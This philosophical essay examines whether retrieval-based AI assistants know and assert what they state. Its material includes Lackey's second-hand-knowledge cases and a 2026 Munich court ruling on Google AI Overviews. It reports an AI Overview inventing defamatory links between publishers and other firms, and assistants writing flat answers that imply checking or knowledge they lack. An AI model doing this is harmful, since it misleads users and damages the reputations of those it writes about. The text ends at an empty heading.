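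Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener pictures Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. A user can likewise learn that the Centre Pompidou has closed by imagining an informant who tells her so. Mallory calls this way of gaining knowledge quasi-testimony.

The main rival explanation is that people who talk to chatbots are deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, came to think so after his secretary tried it. In its best-known role, ELIZA parodied a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. The secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was imagining a conversation than that she believed the program was a person. Her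 request fits either explanation, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, and argues only that delusion is neither necessary nor normal.

If he is right, a flat answer presents a character as knowing something, and users don't confuse the character with the machine, just as theatregoers don't think the actor playing Brutus is a murderer. But users still have to decide which parts of the fiction to believe about the real world. Someone told where Crotone lies on the Italian boot learns the town's location without concluding that Italy is made of leather. Suppose an assistant writes, "I checked the museum's website, and the building is closed until 2030." The user should believe that the building is closed, but she must also decide whether to believe that something checked the website. Theatre and maps have familiar conventions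 about what to take literally. It is much less clear that assistants do, and experiments are needed to find out how readers take their answers.

### Instruments and libraries

Mallory compares learning from chatbots with learning from scientific instruments and measuring devices. Almotahari suggests in a footnote that language models might be like reliable clocks, which are indicators rather than informants. The distinction comes from the philosopher Edward Craig. An informant tells people things, while an indicator lets them find things out by observing it. A friend who says that it is raining is an informant, but if she walks in with a wet umbrella, she is an indicator. An indicator needs a dependable connection with the facts, but it doesn't need beliefs, interests or respect for anyone.

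However, an instrument can mislead people without claiming anything. A fuel gauge stuck at full can leave a driver stranded, because its place on the dashboard suggests that it is connected to the tank and working. An assistant's answer about opening hours likewise suggests a working connection with the museum. If assistants are instruments, the complaint that they present knowledge they lack can be restated as the complaint that they look connected to the facts when they aren't. This is more serious for assistants because their connection to the facts varies from question to question. A gauge, like the shop's stock notice, has one fixed connection, and its owner soon learns if it is broken.

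A library is a closer comparison for a system that retrieves documents. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have asked whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library takes no position on the Centre Pompidou's hours, even if the people who wrote its guidebooks do, and a reader can check a guidebook's date. An assistant that only handed over passages would be much like a library. But most assistants write new sentences, and the "yes" in "Yes, it is open on Mondays" may not appear in any of the retrieved pages. A librarian who glanced at a shelf and said "Yes, it's open" would be responsible for that claim.

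### Speaking on someone's behalf

When a computer announces a gate change over an airport loudspeaker, passengers assume the airport is telling them about the gate, whether or not the computer itself can assert anything. An assistant's answers might likewise be proxy assertions, which are made on behalf of another party who is responsible for them. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, and Löhr quotes several others with similar views. Philip Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, and says that ultimate responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel assign it to the engineers who designed the system, or to other people and corporations.

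The proxy account works well when the party behind the system has something to say. If the Centre Pompidou put a chatbot on its website to tell visitors about the closure, the museum would be speaking through it. The account works less well for a general assistant, whose provider has no view about the museum. Unlike a press officer's client, who approves the statement she reads out, the provider has approved the system, but probably nobody at the company has ever seen the sentence about Monday hours.

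A company could still accept responsibility in advance for whatever its system writes, as a government might for an ambassador with wide powers. But the original problem would then apply to the company. If a flat assertion represents the asserter as knowing, and the asserter is the company, then the answer presents the company as knowing something that nobody there has considered. Companies know things that no single employee knows, such as how many chairs are in a warehouse, but they know them because they keep the records, and an assistant's provider doesn't keep the museum's timetable.

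Löhr objects instead that the proxy account leaves nobody answerable to the person addressed. A speaker who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays is responsible to that friend for the claim being true and for having good reason to make it. Normally the speaker doesn't owe this to the rest of the community. Philosophers already worry about "responsibility gaps", such as when a self-driving car hurts someone and no one can fairly be held to account. Löhr thinks chatbots create a more personal gap, because the missing responsibility is owed to a particular listener.

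His main example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary home assistant that keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. If she uses it to order chocolate from Amazon and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology, as the proxy account predicts. But if it tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks she can't reasonably hold Amazon responsible, because the company sold her a device that needs time to learn and no engineer controls what it says. If it keeps making such mistakes for months, Amazon may be liable for a defective product, but that is a complaint about the device rather than about being told something false. He concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers to extend it.

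The example relies heavily on a device that learns in its owner's home and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes. The provider of an assistant that answers from the web has more control. It chooses the search engine and the instructions to the model, and it can check sentences it couldn't predict by adding a step that compares each statement with the retrieved passages, as Qian and colleagues did. But Löhr has identified something that even a better product would lack. A traveller who finds the museum closed can complain to the provider, which may fix the fault, but nobody there can give her their reasons for saying it was open, because no one there said it.

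### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

In LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich had to decide who makes the statements in an assistant's answers. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows at the top of its search results. The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and one of its subsidiaries, which publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond.

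On January 20, 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It said the publishers lured customers into subscription traps and often changed names to avoid identification. A second overview, on January 26, added that the shop billed people based on telephone calls that had never happened. Both overviews connected the publishers with other firms and cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and didn't mention the publishers.

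The publishers emailed Google a warning letter on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. On February 10 a search still produced a similar text.

Google argued that the statements in the summary were not its own. It said that its search engine automatically displayed third-party information without adopting it, and that it could be liable only after someone had told it about an obvious violation. It also said the links showed sensible users that the summary was based on other people's content. At the hearing, Google added that users could check the links and generally knew that they should, because AI-generated information shouldn't be trusted blindly. It also pointed to review sites where customers had complained about the publishers.

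The court disagreed and held that the overviews were Google's own content. They contained an evaluation of the results in new words and under new headings, from the opening "yes" to the closing advice, rather than just a list of what others had written. Above all, they included statements that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other firms. Google had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms, so the court held that it had to accept the output as its own.

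The links and general warnings about AI also did not help Google. Under German press law, a publisher can be liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. LG München I applied the same reasoning to the overviews, which could be understood on their own and did not indicate that they might be unreliable. The judges also observed that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google could have compared the overviews with the pages they drew on, without contacting their writers, but it had not done so even after the publishers complained.

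PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that an affidavit from the German publishers and booksellers' association established that the publishers had no connection with the other firms. Google offered no substantial evidence against it. The court prohibited most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered Google to pay 80 percent of the court costs. PPC Land also describes a September 2025 decision in which a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

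The Munich decision is a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance. Google has announced it will appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an undated tracker entry on the case, lists the injunction as in force.

### What liability shows about assertion

The ruling does show that a court can find a claim in an AI answer without first establishing that a mind produced it. German courts interpret a statement by what an unbiased and sensible public would take it to mean, whatever the speaker intended. LG München I applied this test to text that no person had written and readily identified factual claims in it. So even if an assistant can't assert anything, its answer may still contain a claim for which someone is responsible. Mallory could say that the judges were describing what is true in the game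 of make-believe, although the fines are real.

It doesn't follow that Google asserted anything in the philosophers' sense. This kind of liability doesn't require fault, only that Google caused an unlawful interference with the publishers' rights. A landowner may likewise have to deal with a tree that threatens a neighbour's house, though he has asserted nothing. The comparison isn't perfect, because this interference consisted of statements and the court had to decide whose they were. But the court attributed them to Google partly for a practical reason. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the statements, so a narrower rule for Google would have left a gap in the publishers' legal protection. That is a good reason to hold Google liable, but it isn't evidence about who asserted the statements.

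Some of the overview's statements counted as opinions, which German law protects strongly. The court gave these opinions less weight because they came from an algorithm and didn't express any person's conviction. It could therefore treat the overview as Google's own statement without supposing that anyone at Google believed it, let alone knew it to be true. The ruling doesn't supply an argument that whoever asserts a flat answer presents itself as knowing it.

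Implied claims are even harder to bring under such a ruling. The publishers also asked the court to prohibit the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. They lost on this point because neither overview contained the statement, and readers might at most have inferred it. A court can prohibit an implied claim only if it is factual and readers can't avoid inferring it. Users may well infer from a link that the assistant read the page, or even checked it against others, but they could easily avoid that conclusion. The legal test is much stricter than Grice's account of what an utterance conveys.

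Finally, the publishers who won the case were the subject of the overviews, and nobody who had searched for the shop and believed the answer was a party. The ruling makes Google answerable to those whose reputation an overview damages. It does not settle Löhr's question about the listener, and it would be little help to a traveller who finds the Centre Pompidou closed, because that complaint has nothing to do with anyone's reputation.

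## The view that the assistant can know and state what it has read

Suppose a user asks whether the Centre Pompidou is open on Mondays, the system retrieves the museum's own press release, and the assistant writes, "No, the building is closed for works until 2030." On the third view, this answer is not misleading. The assistant correctly reported a reliable source, so it knows that the museum is closed, or comes close enough to knowing that the difference doesn't matter to anyone who relies on the answer.

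The boldest version comes from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose "Whole Hog Thesis" holds that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans" and can know, believe and desire things. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes the thesis and objects that they never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be. A more cautious version assumes much less. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have unified beliefs or human-like understanding, but it would allow words such as "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. A defender can then say that, for this one fact about the museum, something in the system does the job that knowledge does in a person. Accounts of knowledge differ on what that job is.

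### What knowing requires of a system that reads

The traditional account says that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she has good justification for it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt this and four other definitions to language models. Some of the others are less demanding, such as one that counts any true belief as knowledge. Whether a model knows something may depend on the definition, so the researchers also asked 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they prefer and whether models really know anything. These are separate questions, since someone can accept the traditional account and still think that no model satisfies it.

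Retrieval helps most with justification. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data, and calls this an unjustified assertion. With the tracking record in its prompt, the model would have the evidence that a human clerk has. The paper denies that models have beliefs, but argues that people can still judge whether enough evidence supports an output.

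Whether the assistant has beliefs is harder to settle. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues briefly that models have beliefs because they seem to know things, such as the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it. Krzanowski and Lipińska, like Magnus, reason in the opposite direction, from the absence of belief to the absence of knowledge, and they call it a category mistake to attribute human-like knowledge to models. Both arguments accept that knowledge requires belief, but each starts from what the other denies, so deciding between them requires other grounds.

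One could ask whether the whole system, instead of the bare model, has knowledge or beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) denied that a simple question-answering system really has beliefs, but thought it at least made sense to suggest that a complete dialogue system does. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he found it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. An assistant that decides to search, reads the results and searches again is less passive. It can discover that a museum has closed since its training ended, though only by reading more text.

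Researchers can also define belief in a way that they can measure. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's belief in a hypothesis *H* as a probability. Given background knowledge θ, supporting evidence *E* should raise that probability, so that P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ), and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The models were confident and accurate when they received true evidence, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate. The first result is encouraging for an assistant with only the press release in its prompt. The others are a problem in practice, because a search often returns the press release along with an old timetable and a page about another place.

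According to reliabilism, the second main account, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The knower doesn't need to be able to give reasons for it, just as people recognise faces without being able to explain how. Vallor and Wu (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people implicitly take a reliabilist attitude to machine learning, although, as the title indicates, they don't think it is sufficient.

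For an assistant, the process has at least two parts, since the page has to be right and the model has to report it correctly. If 95 percent of the pages it retrieves are right, it reports 95 percent of pages correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent, then about 90 percent of its answers (0.95 × 0.95) correctly report a correct page. How reliable the process is also depends on how one describes it. "Reporting a museum's announcement of its own closure" is surely very reliable, while "answering questions about opening hours from whatever the search engine ranks highest" is less so, and both descriptions fit the same answer. Reliabilists face this difficulty with people too, and have no agreed solution. But if the narrower description is fair, the assistant easily meets the reliabilist standard, provided that it has beliefs at all.

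A third account identifies knowledge by what it enables someone to do. Knowing that the museum is closed means, roughly, having that information in a form that guides successful action. *Defining Knowledge* includes a similar definition, which ties knowledge to making correct predictions. A user could test the assistant by asking it whether the museum is open, then asking it to plan a Monday in Paris, and then to book the tickets. If the closure affects all three responses, the system is using the information much as a person would. If it reports the closure but then schedules a visit for 11 am, it has stated the fact correctly without using it to plan.

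*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a related argument about language agents, which use English sentences to represent information and guide what they do. It argues that many theories of belief imply that such agents can have beliefs, partly because beliefs can explain their behaviour. The paper allows that theories that define belief by how human minds work may not agree. A retrieved passage is also ordinary language that affects what the system does next, even if only for one answer. This is probably the most promising account for the third view, but a single answer about opening hours provides almost no evidence that the assistant satisfies it.

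### Proto-assertion

Even if an assistant can know that the museum is closed, it must also be able to state it. Butlin and Viebahn deny that it can, on the grounds that nothing can be bad for an assistant. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, see strong arguments on both sides. Chatbots usually defend or withdraw a statement when challenged, and they also seem to switch between asserting, asking and warning. But assertion seems to require understanding, beliefs and intentions, some grasp of what the listener thinks, and the right relation to the norms of assertion. It is doubtful that chatbots fully meet any of these conditions.

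Williams and Bayne consider two existing compromises and reject both. The first is proxy assertion. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request she makes in the shop is really his. A general chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position. Even when it does, as when a police department endorses whatever its AI system writes about traffic fines, Williams and Bayne see a dilemma. If the chatbot is like someone reading out a script, the account ignores how much the chatbot itself contributes. If it is like a spokesperson who interprets her employer's position, it makes its own assertions about what the employer thinks, and so needs the abilities that the proxy account was supposed to do without.

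The second compromise treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. On Mallory's account, there is no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop for an imaginary conversation. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as appearance. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made them treat true statements as false. A calculator has no comparable internal patterns. Other researchers have urged caution about earlier studies of this kind, and Williams and Bayne conclude only that the models probably have states that are somewhat like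 beliefs.

Williams and Bayne base their own proposal on how children learn to speak. A toddler who is asked what she did today says "zoo!" Although she seems to be telling her parent that she went to the zoo, as her older brother might, she may have only a confused idea of what the word means, little sense of what her parent already knows, and no concern for her reputation as a truthful person. She does respond to correction, for example when someone tells her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne doubt that she becomes able to assert things at an exact moment. They call her a proto-asserter, meaning that she has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only in part. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel disagree, because they can't see what it would mean to assert something to some degree.

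Chatbots are also proto-asserters on this proposal, though their strengths differ from a toddler's. They probably grasp many concepts more firmly, and their behaviour fits the norms of assertion better. Not everything that gives information is a proto-asserter. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to complain. Williams and Bayne reply that this thermometer can't defend or explain a reading, and has no abstract states that resemble beliefs.

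The proposal explains why people's intuitions about chatbots conflict, and it is more plausible than treating the newest assistant and a pocket calculator alike. But it only partly answers the charge of misrepresentation. A parent who hears "zoo!" makes allowances because the child's speech shows how young she is, whereas an assistant's polished paragraph about the Centre Pompidou contains no such sign. If the assistant is only partly capable of asserting things, a reader who takes its answer as an ordinary assertion will credit it with a fuller ability than it has.

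### The teacher who doesn't believe her own lesson

Another defence grants that the assistant doesn't know what it states but argues that it doesn't need to. In Lackey's example, a creationist teacher named Stella teaches evolution accurately without believing it, and her pupils seem to learn it from her. Carter and Nickel note in *On Testimony and Transmission* that Lackey also uses this example to argue against the knowledge norm. If Stella does nothing wrong in teaching evolution, then a speaker can properly assert something that she doesn't know.

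Paul Faulkner defends the transmission view by replying that Stella may not know that humans evolved, but the scientists behind her textbooks do, and perhaps it is enough that somebody earlier in the chain had the knowledge. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which nobody did. Three devout physicists, funded by a religious foundation, expect to show that a particle whose existence would refute one of their religious beliefs does not appear. One detects it, and the other two review the paper for *Nature*, repeat the experiment and confirm the result, but none of the three can bring themselves to believe it. Stella then teaches the result to her physics class. The pupils seem to learn that the particle exists, although neither Stella nor any of the physicists knew it.

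The museum question is simpler, because somebody at the Centre Pompidou knew that it was closing. A traveller can therefore learn of the closure through an assistant even on Faulkner's version of the transmission view. The case of the physicists matters more when an assistant reaches a conclusion that nobody had reached before. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio imagines HealthBot-X, a medical system without beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no doctor can explain them. His partner enters his records, and the system suggests a rare disorder called stiff-person syndrome and an antibody test for it. The doctors come to believe the diagnosis and then confirm it. Baggio argues that this case has the same structure as Stella's, since HealthBot-X could teach her biology lesson just as well.

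One objection is that the doctors learn from the antibody test, not from the system. Baggio replies that the system had already given them some understanding and led them to consider the test. The doctors' case is still less convincing than the original one, because Stella's pupils can reasonably just accept what she tells them, while a careful doctor would treat an untested diagnosis as something to check.

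The comparison with Stella has another weakness. Carter and Nickel contrast her with Ian, an eight-year-old who telephones an internet provider for his father, who has lost his voice, and repeats the instructions to him without understanding them. His father fixes the connection, but defenders of the transmission view can say that Ian only passed on a message. Stella consulted good sources, recognised what the evidence supported and presented it to her class as an expert. An assistant that quotes the press release is passing on a message, as Ian did, but one that combines several pages into an answer is acting more like Stella, and it is much less clear that it has her judgement about which sources deserve trust.

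Stella's case therefore supports only part of the third view. An assistant that knows nothing might not be breaking any rule by answering, but the case gives no reason to think that the assistant knows.

### Testimony without a human teller

Lackey herself would not extend her argument to machines. Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that she reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Other philosophers require a testifier to be responsible for what she says, or to be someone others can trust rather than merely rely on. Freiman accepts that machines lack all this and proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three main conditions. The output must express a proposition, an AI must generate it without direct human involvement, and receiving it must feel similar to hearing from a person.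 Questions about trust and responsibility concern the people and institutions behind the machine.

One of Freiman's examples works much like retrieval. Helen, a virtual assistant for information about COVID-19, could tell users that people had received 2,414,347,324 vaccine doses as of June 21, 2021. It took the figure from a World Health Organization dashboard, and no human had composed the sentence or decided to send it. A recorded announcement at a railway station and a text message read aloud by a phone are different because a person wrote them.

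But Freiman's full definition is too generous because it doesn't mention reliability. Under it, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the statement is true. An assistant that guessed the right answer would meet the definition if it sounded human enough.

Baggio thinks that an AI system's output can count as testimony because people can judge the system by whether it reliably does what its designers made it to do. They can judge a heart in the same way, by whether it pumps blood reliably, without supposing that it follows rules or deserves blame. Wheeler (2020) also argues, in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, that at least some robots can testify. A master's thesis from Virginia Tech, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, more cautiously recommends treating AI as if it were a human testifier where that helps to answer a question.

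Everyday practice supports these proposals. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) observes that people already evaluate AI outputs for truth, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources. People may be wrong to cite a chatbot, but if testimony requires only a reliable source of statements, an assistant that retrieves good pages and reports them well can provide it.

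### A true answer from an unreliable page

Suppose that instead of the press release, the assistant finds a website that invents closures of famous buildings to attract readers. One of its inventions is that the Centre Pompidou is closed until 2030. The assistant repeats this claim, which happens to be true.

The assistant doesn't know that the museum is closed, at least on any account that requires more than true belief. A reliabilist will say that copying from such a website is a bad way to reach the truth, even when the copying is accurate. The traditional account has more trouble, because the page may look respectable and so seem to provide justification. Edmund Gettier made this kind of problem famous in 1963. In a version that Baggio retells, a student sees her classmate Nogot driving a Ford, which he says is his, and concludes that somebody in the class owns a Ford. Somebody does,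 but it is Havit, another classmate. Her conclusion is true and she has good reasons for it, but she doesn't know it, because her reasons have nothing to do with what makes it true.

Some errors in a source do less damage. Baggio contrasts the Ford case with that of a man who looks at his excellent watch, reads 2:58 pm and concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. The watch is a minute fast. He still knows that he isn't late, because he could replace the false premise with a similar true one, that it is about three o'clock. A travel page might likewise report that the Centre Pompidou closed on September 20, 2025, two days before it actually did. An assistant that relied on this page in December 2026 could still be in a good position to say that the building is closed. If it relied on the website of invented closures, it would have no similar true premise to use instead.

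A person who believed the same website wouldn't know either, so the case gives no special reason to deny knowledge to machines. But it does limit the third view, because accurate reading alone lets the assistant know, at most, what the page reports. Whether the assistant also knows that the museum is closed depends on the page.

### A right answer that depends on the wording

In the other hard case, the page is excellent and the answer is right, but the assistant would have answered differently if the page had used different words.

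If the press release had announced that the museum would stay open, the assistant would have reported that instead. This is a virtue in itself, since a reader ought to follow what she reads, but Robert Audi's worry about Stella applies here. If she would teach whatever her school required, true or false, then pupils who rely on her word alone have a belief that could easily have been false, and so they don't know. Carter and Nickel reply that their version avoids the problem because Stella chooses what to teach in an elective course. An assistant that repeats whatever it retrieves is closer to Audi's Stella. Whether its reports could easily have been false depends entirely on its sources. A museum's announcement about its own building may be a good enough source, because it could not easily have been wrong.

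Alternatively, the page might have given the same information in other words. Imagine that the assistant answers correctly when the press release says "closed until 2030", but would have said the museum was open if it had read "the building will welcome visitors again in 2030". This is more damaging, since the assistant would be right only because the press release happened to use the first wording. The possibility is realistic, as *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that models' accuracy on factual questions shifts with expressions of certainty or doubt in the prompt.

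People depend on wording too. Someone who would have misunderstood a lawyer's version of the notice can still learn from the plain version that the museum is closed. If only a bizarre paraphrase would mislead the assistant, its answer is about as secure as a careful person's. But if a routine rewording would reverse the answer, the assistant doesn't know that the museum is closed, even with the museum's own announcement in its prompt. A developer can test this by rewording the passage in several natural ways and asking the question again.

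## Whether second-hand knowledge is enough, and what naming the source changes

Suppose an assistant passes that test. It has the Centre Pompidou's press release in its prompt, and any natural rewording would have produced the same answer. It knows that the building is closed until 2030, as far as such a system can know anything. But its knowledge is second-hand and may rest on a single sentence from the museum. Philosophers, mostly using the example of an imaginary doctor, disagree about whether a person in that position may state the fact without qualification.

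### A diagnosis on a student's word

Lackey (2011), in *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge*, argues that a speaker can know something and still lack the authority to assert it. In her main example, Matilda, who has been an oncologist at a teaching hospital for fifteen years, orders an ultrasound and an MRI scan for Derek, who has severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on Matilda's day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's next appointment, Nancy tells Matilda that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, but has no time to give details or reasons. Matilda then flatly and correctly tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

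Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis, because it is true, she believes it, and she has good reason to trust a reliable student. But Lackey thinks Matilda should not have said it, because an oncologist ought to be able to explain a diagnosis at least in part. If Derek asked how large the tumour was, he would discover that she had not seen his results, and he would rightly feel cheated.

Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, who reject this verdict, sum up the principle behind it. A speaker is not in a proper position to assert that *p* if:

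- she is an expert on whether *p*;
- her knowledge that *p* is second-hand;
- that knowledge is isolated, meaning that she knows almost nothing else that bears on whether *p*.

All three conditions matter. If Nancy had described the scans in detail, Matilda's knowledge would not have been isolated. Lackey also sees nothing epistemically wrong with Matilda mentioning the diagnosis to her husband over dinner, where she isn't speaking as Derek's oncologist. If Lackey is right about the appointment, the stronger version of the knowledge norm is false, because knowing something is not always enough to assert it properly.

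### What is wrong with Matilda's statement

Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, answers that Matilda doesn't know that Derek has cancer. If Derek asks whether he needs surgery or whether the cancer might spread, she can only say that she doesn't know. Anderson adds that a person who knows something deserves credit for getting it right, and the credit for the diagnosis belongs to Nancy, who read the scans. By this argument, a passenger who hears from a guard that her train is cancelled wouldn't know that it is. But she does know, although she can't say why and did nothing except listen. Anderson thinks that a diagnosis is too complex to be known in this way, but Derek would learn something definite and terrible just from hearing that he has cancer.

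In *Assertion: Knowledge Is Enough*, Simion (2016) allows that Nancy's word may give Matilda knowledge, but thinks it is too little support for such serious news. Simion thinks Matilda could properly have passed on the same bare diagnosis if it had come from the chief physician, though her knowledge would have been just as isolated and second-hand. But a doctor who had seen two blood test results herself should probably still wait for more. So Matilda needs stronger evidence rather than a different kind of evidence.

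Simion also doubts that this need comes from a rule about assertion. A driver within the speed limit should slow down if a child in the back is carsick, but this is a moral requirement that happens to concern speed, not a traffic rule. Similarly, the need for strong evidence before telling someone he has cancer may be a moral requirement that happens to concern evidence. When less is at stake, one person's word is enough, as when a cleaning company tells a customer that her house is clean because an employee said so.

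Bird and Hills doubt that Matilda did anything wrong. In their first counterexample, a general practitioner orders blood tests because she suspects that a patient still has a viral infection. The laboratory reports that he is anaemic instead, and she tells him so. She is a medical expert with isolated second-hand knowledge, yet her statement seems proper. In case someone objects that she lacks the expertise to analyse the blood herself, Bird and Hills also imagine a haematologist who has it. Her laboratory sends her the underlying data only when they are hard to interpret, and otherwise just the result. It would be strange to say that she can't tell a patient a routine result until she has redone the analysis.

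Bird and Hills use a later case to answer another of Lackey's examples, in which a negligent NASA manager tells a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. He knows this only because a co-worker told him that morning. Bird and Hills compare him with Jada Jones, an expert advising a committee on a nuclear power plant design that uses O-rings. Asked for an example of an O-ring failing, she cites *Challenger*, which she knows about only from colleagues who studied the disaster. She makes the same statement as the manager on the same kind of basis, and nobody could object. The difference is that the congressional committee had called the manager to explain that disaster. Bird and Hills conclude that he failed in a duty that came with the invitation, and that experts have no such duty in general.

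Their main argument is that science could not work under Lackey's principle. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the public about figures and findings that his colleagues had mostly produced without him. In another example, one team shows by experiment that *p*, and another proves that if *p* is true then so is *q*. Their leader announces both results and concludes that *q* without checking either. Checking them herself would take weeks and would probably be less reliable than the teams' own checks. The principle also has the odd consequence that Matilda could properly tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that whatever Nancy knows is true, but not that he has cancer.

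Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, changes the original case slightly by making Nancy a fellow oncologist who is in the room when Matilda tells Derek the diagnosis. Matilda's knowledge is as isolated and second-hand as before, but her statement no longer seems improper, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. Benton adds that it matters what Derek came for. If he wants the opinion of any competent oncologist, he has it. If he wants Matilda's own opinion, her statement misleads him, and she can correct the impression by saying that she hasn't reviewed the results and offering another appointment. Lackey disagrees, and thinks Derek could still resent a flat diagnosis that came with such a disclaimer.

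Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, side with Lackey and argue that Matilda lacks understanding. She needs to understand why Nancy made this diagnosis and ruled out others. She doesn't need to know what caused Derek's cancer or to understand cancer better in general, since even the world's leading specialist would be no better placed without his results. A maths teacher who can tell a pupil only that the answer key gives a different number has the same shortcoming. Carter and Gordon limit this requirement to certain assertions, since nobody needs such understanding to say that a bird is yellow. They also deny that Matilda breaks only a professional rule, because the rule exists to ensure that doctors understand what their patients need them to understand.

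The general practitioner and the haematologist are convincing counterexamples to the principle as it stands, though Lackey could try to narrow it. Bird and Hills also suggest that people who pay a specialist may expect her personal attention more than patients of a national health service do, which would explain why intuitions about Matilda differ. But even they agree that the NASA manager let the committee down. There is fairly wide agreement that something has gone wrong when a listener reasonably takes a statement to be the speaker's own assessment and it isn't. It remains disputed whether the fault lies in the speaker's knowledge, and whether naming the source corrects it.

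### An assistant with an expert's manner

A reliable second-hand report is enough for a question about museum hours. A user who asks whether the Centre Pompidou is open doesn't want the assistant's own assessment.

Medical questions are different. Suppose a user asks whether she can take two medicines together, and the system retrieves only a one-line warning against it from a leaflet. The assistant writes, as a pharmacist might, "You should not take these together." Much like Matilda, it has a verdict but no reasons. If Derek asked Matilda for her reasons, she would have to admit that she had none, but an assistant will often produce an explanation from parametric memory. That explanation may be good pharmacology and still be unrelated to the leaflet's warning. Carter and Gordon's standard requires the assistant to grasp why the people behind the leaflet reached their verdict. An explanation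 it composes afterwards doesn't show that it does, so asking "Why?" is a weaker test of an assistant than of a doctor.

Suppose the system also retrieves the clinical guideline the leaflet is based on, which covers how the medicines interact, at what doses the problem arises and what a patient could take instead. The assistant can then answer follow-up questions from its sources and adjust its advice if the user mentions that she takes a very low dose. Whatever knowledge it has is still second-hand but no longer isolated, so Lackey's principle doesn't count against it. Her argument is a reason to build systems that retrieve the grounds for a verdict along with the verdict, rather than an objection to retrieval itself.

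An assistant might even meet Lackey's standard without having beliefs. Benton discusses another of her doctors, a paediatrician named Sebastian whose daughter has just been diagnosed with autism. In his grief he has stopped believing that vaccines have no connection with autism, but he still recognises that the evidence shows this and tells parents so. Lackey approves, as she does of Stella, the creationist teacher. She must therefore rank an expert who has the evidence without the belief above one who knows the fact without the evidence. Benton considers this a difficulty for her, but it isn't a contradiction, and it suggests that an assistant's grasp of the reasons may matter more than whether it believes anything.

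An assistant is less clearly an expert, since it holds no post and has not been called before a committee. But if Bird and Hills are right that the listener's expectations come from the relationship, the provider can create those expectations by how it presents the product. A chatbot that a clinic offers as a virtual pharmacist gives patients more reason to expect a considered judgement than a general search assistant does.

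Bird and Hills also point out that the committee chose the NASA manager for his technical credentials, which show that he is reliable when he uses his own expertise, but not that he is a good judge of whom to believe. If he simply repeats what a reliable colleague told him, the committee may gain knowledge, but it can't know that it has. High scores on medical examinations are a similar credential for a language model. They are weak evidence of how well the system chooses web pages, so a user who relies on the scores has no good basis for trusting an answer that came from a single page, even if the page is right.

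### Sentences that suggest first-hand experience

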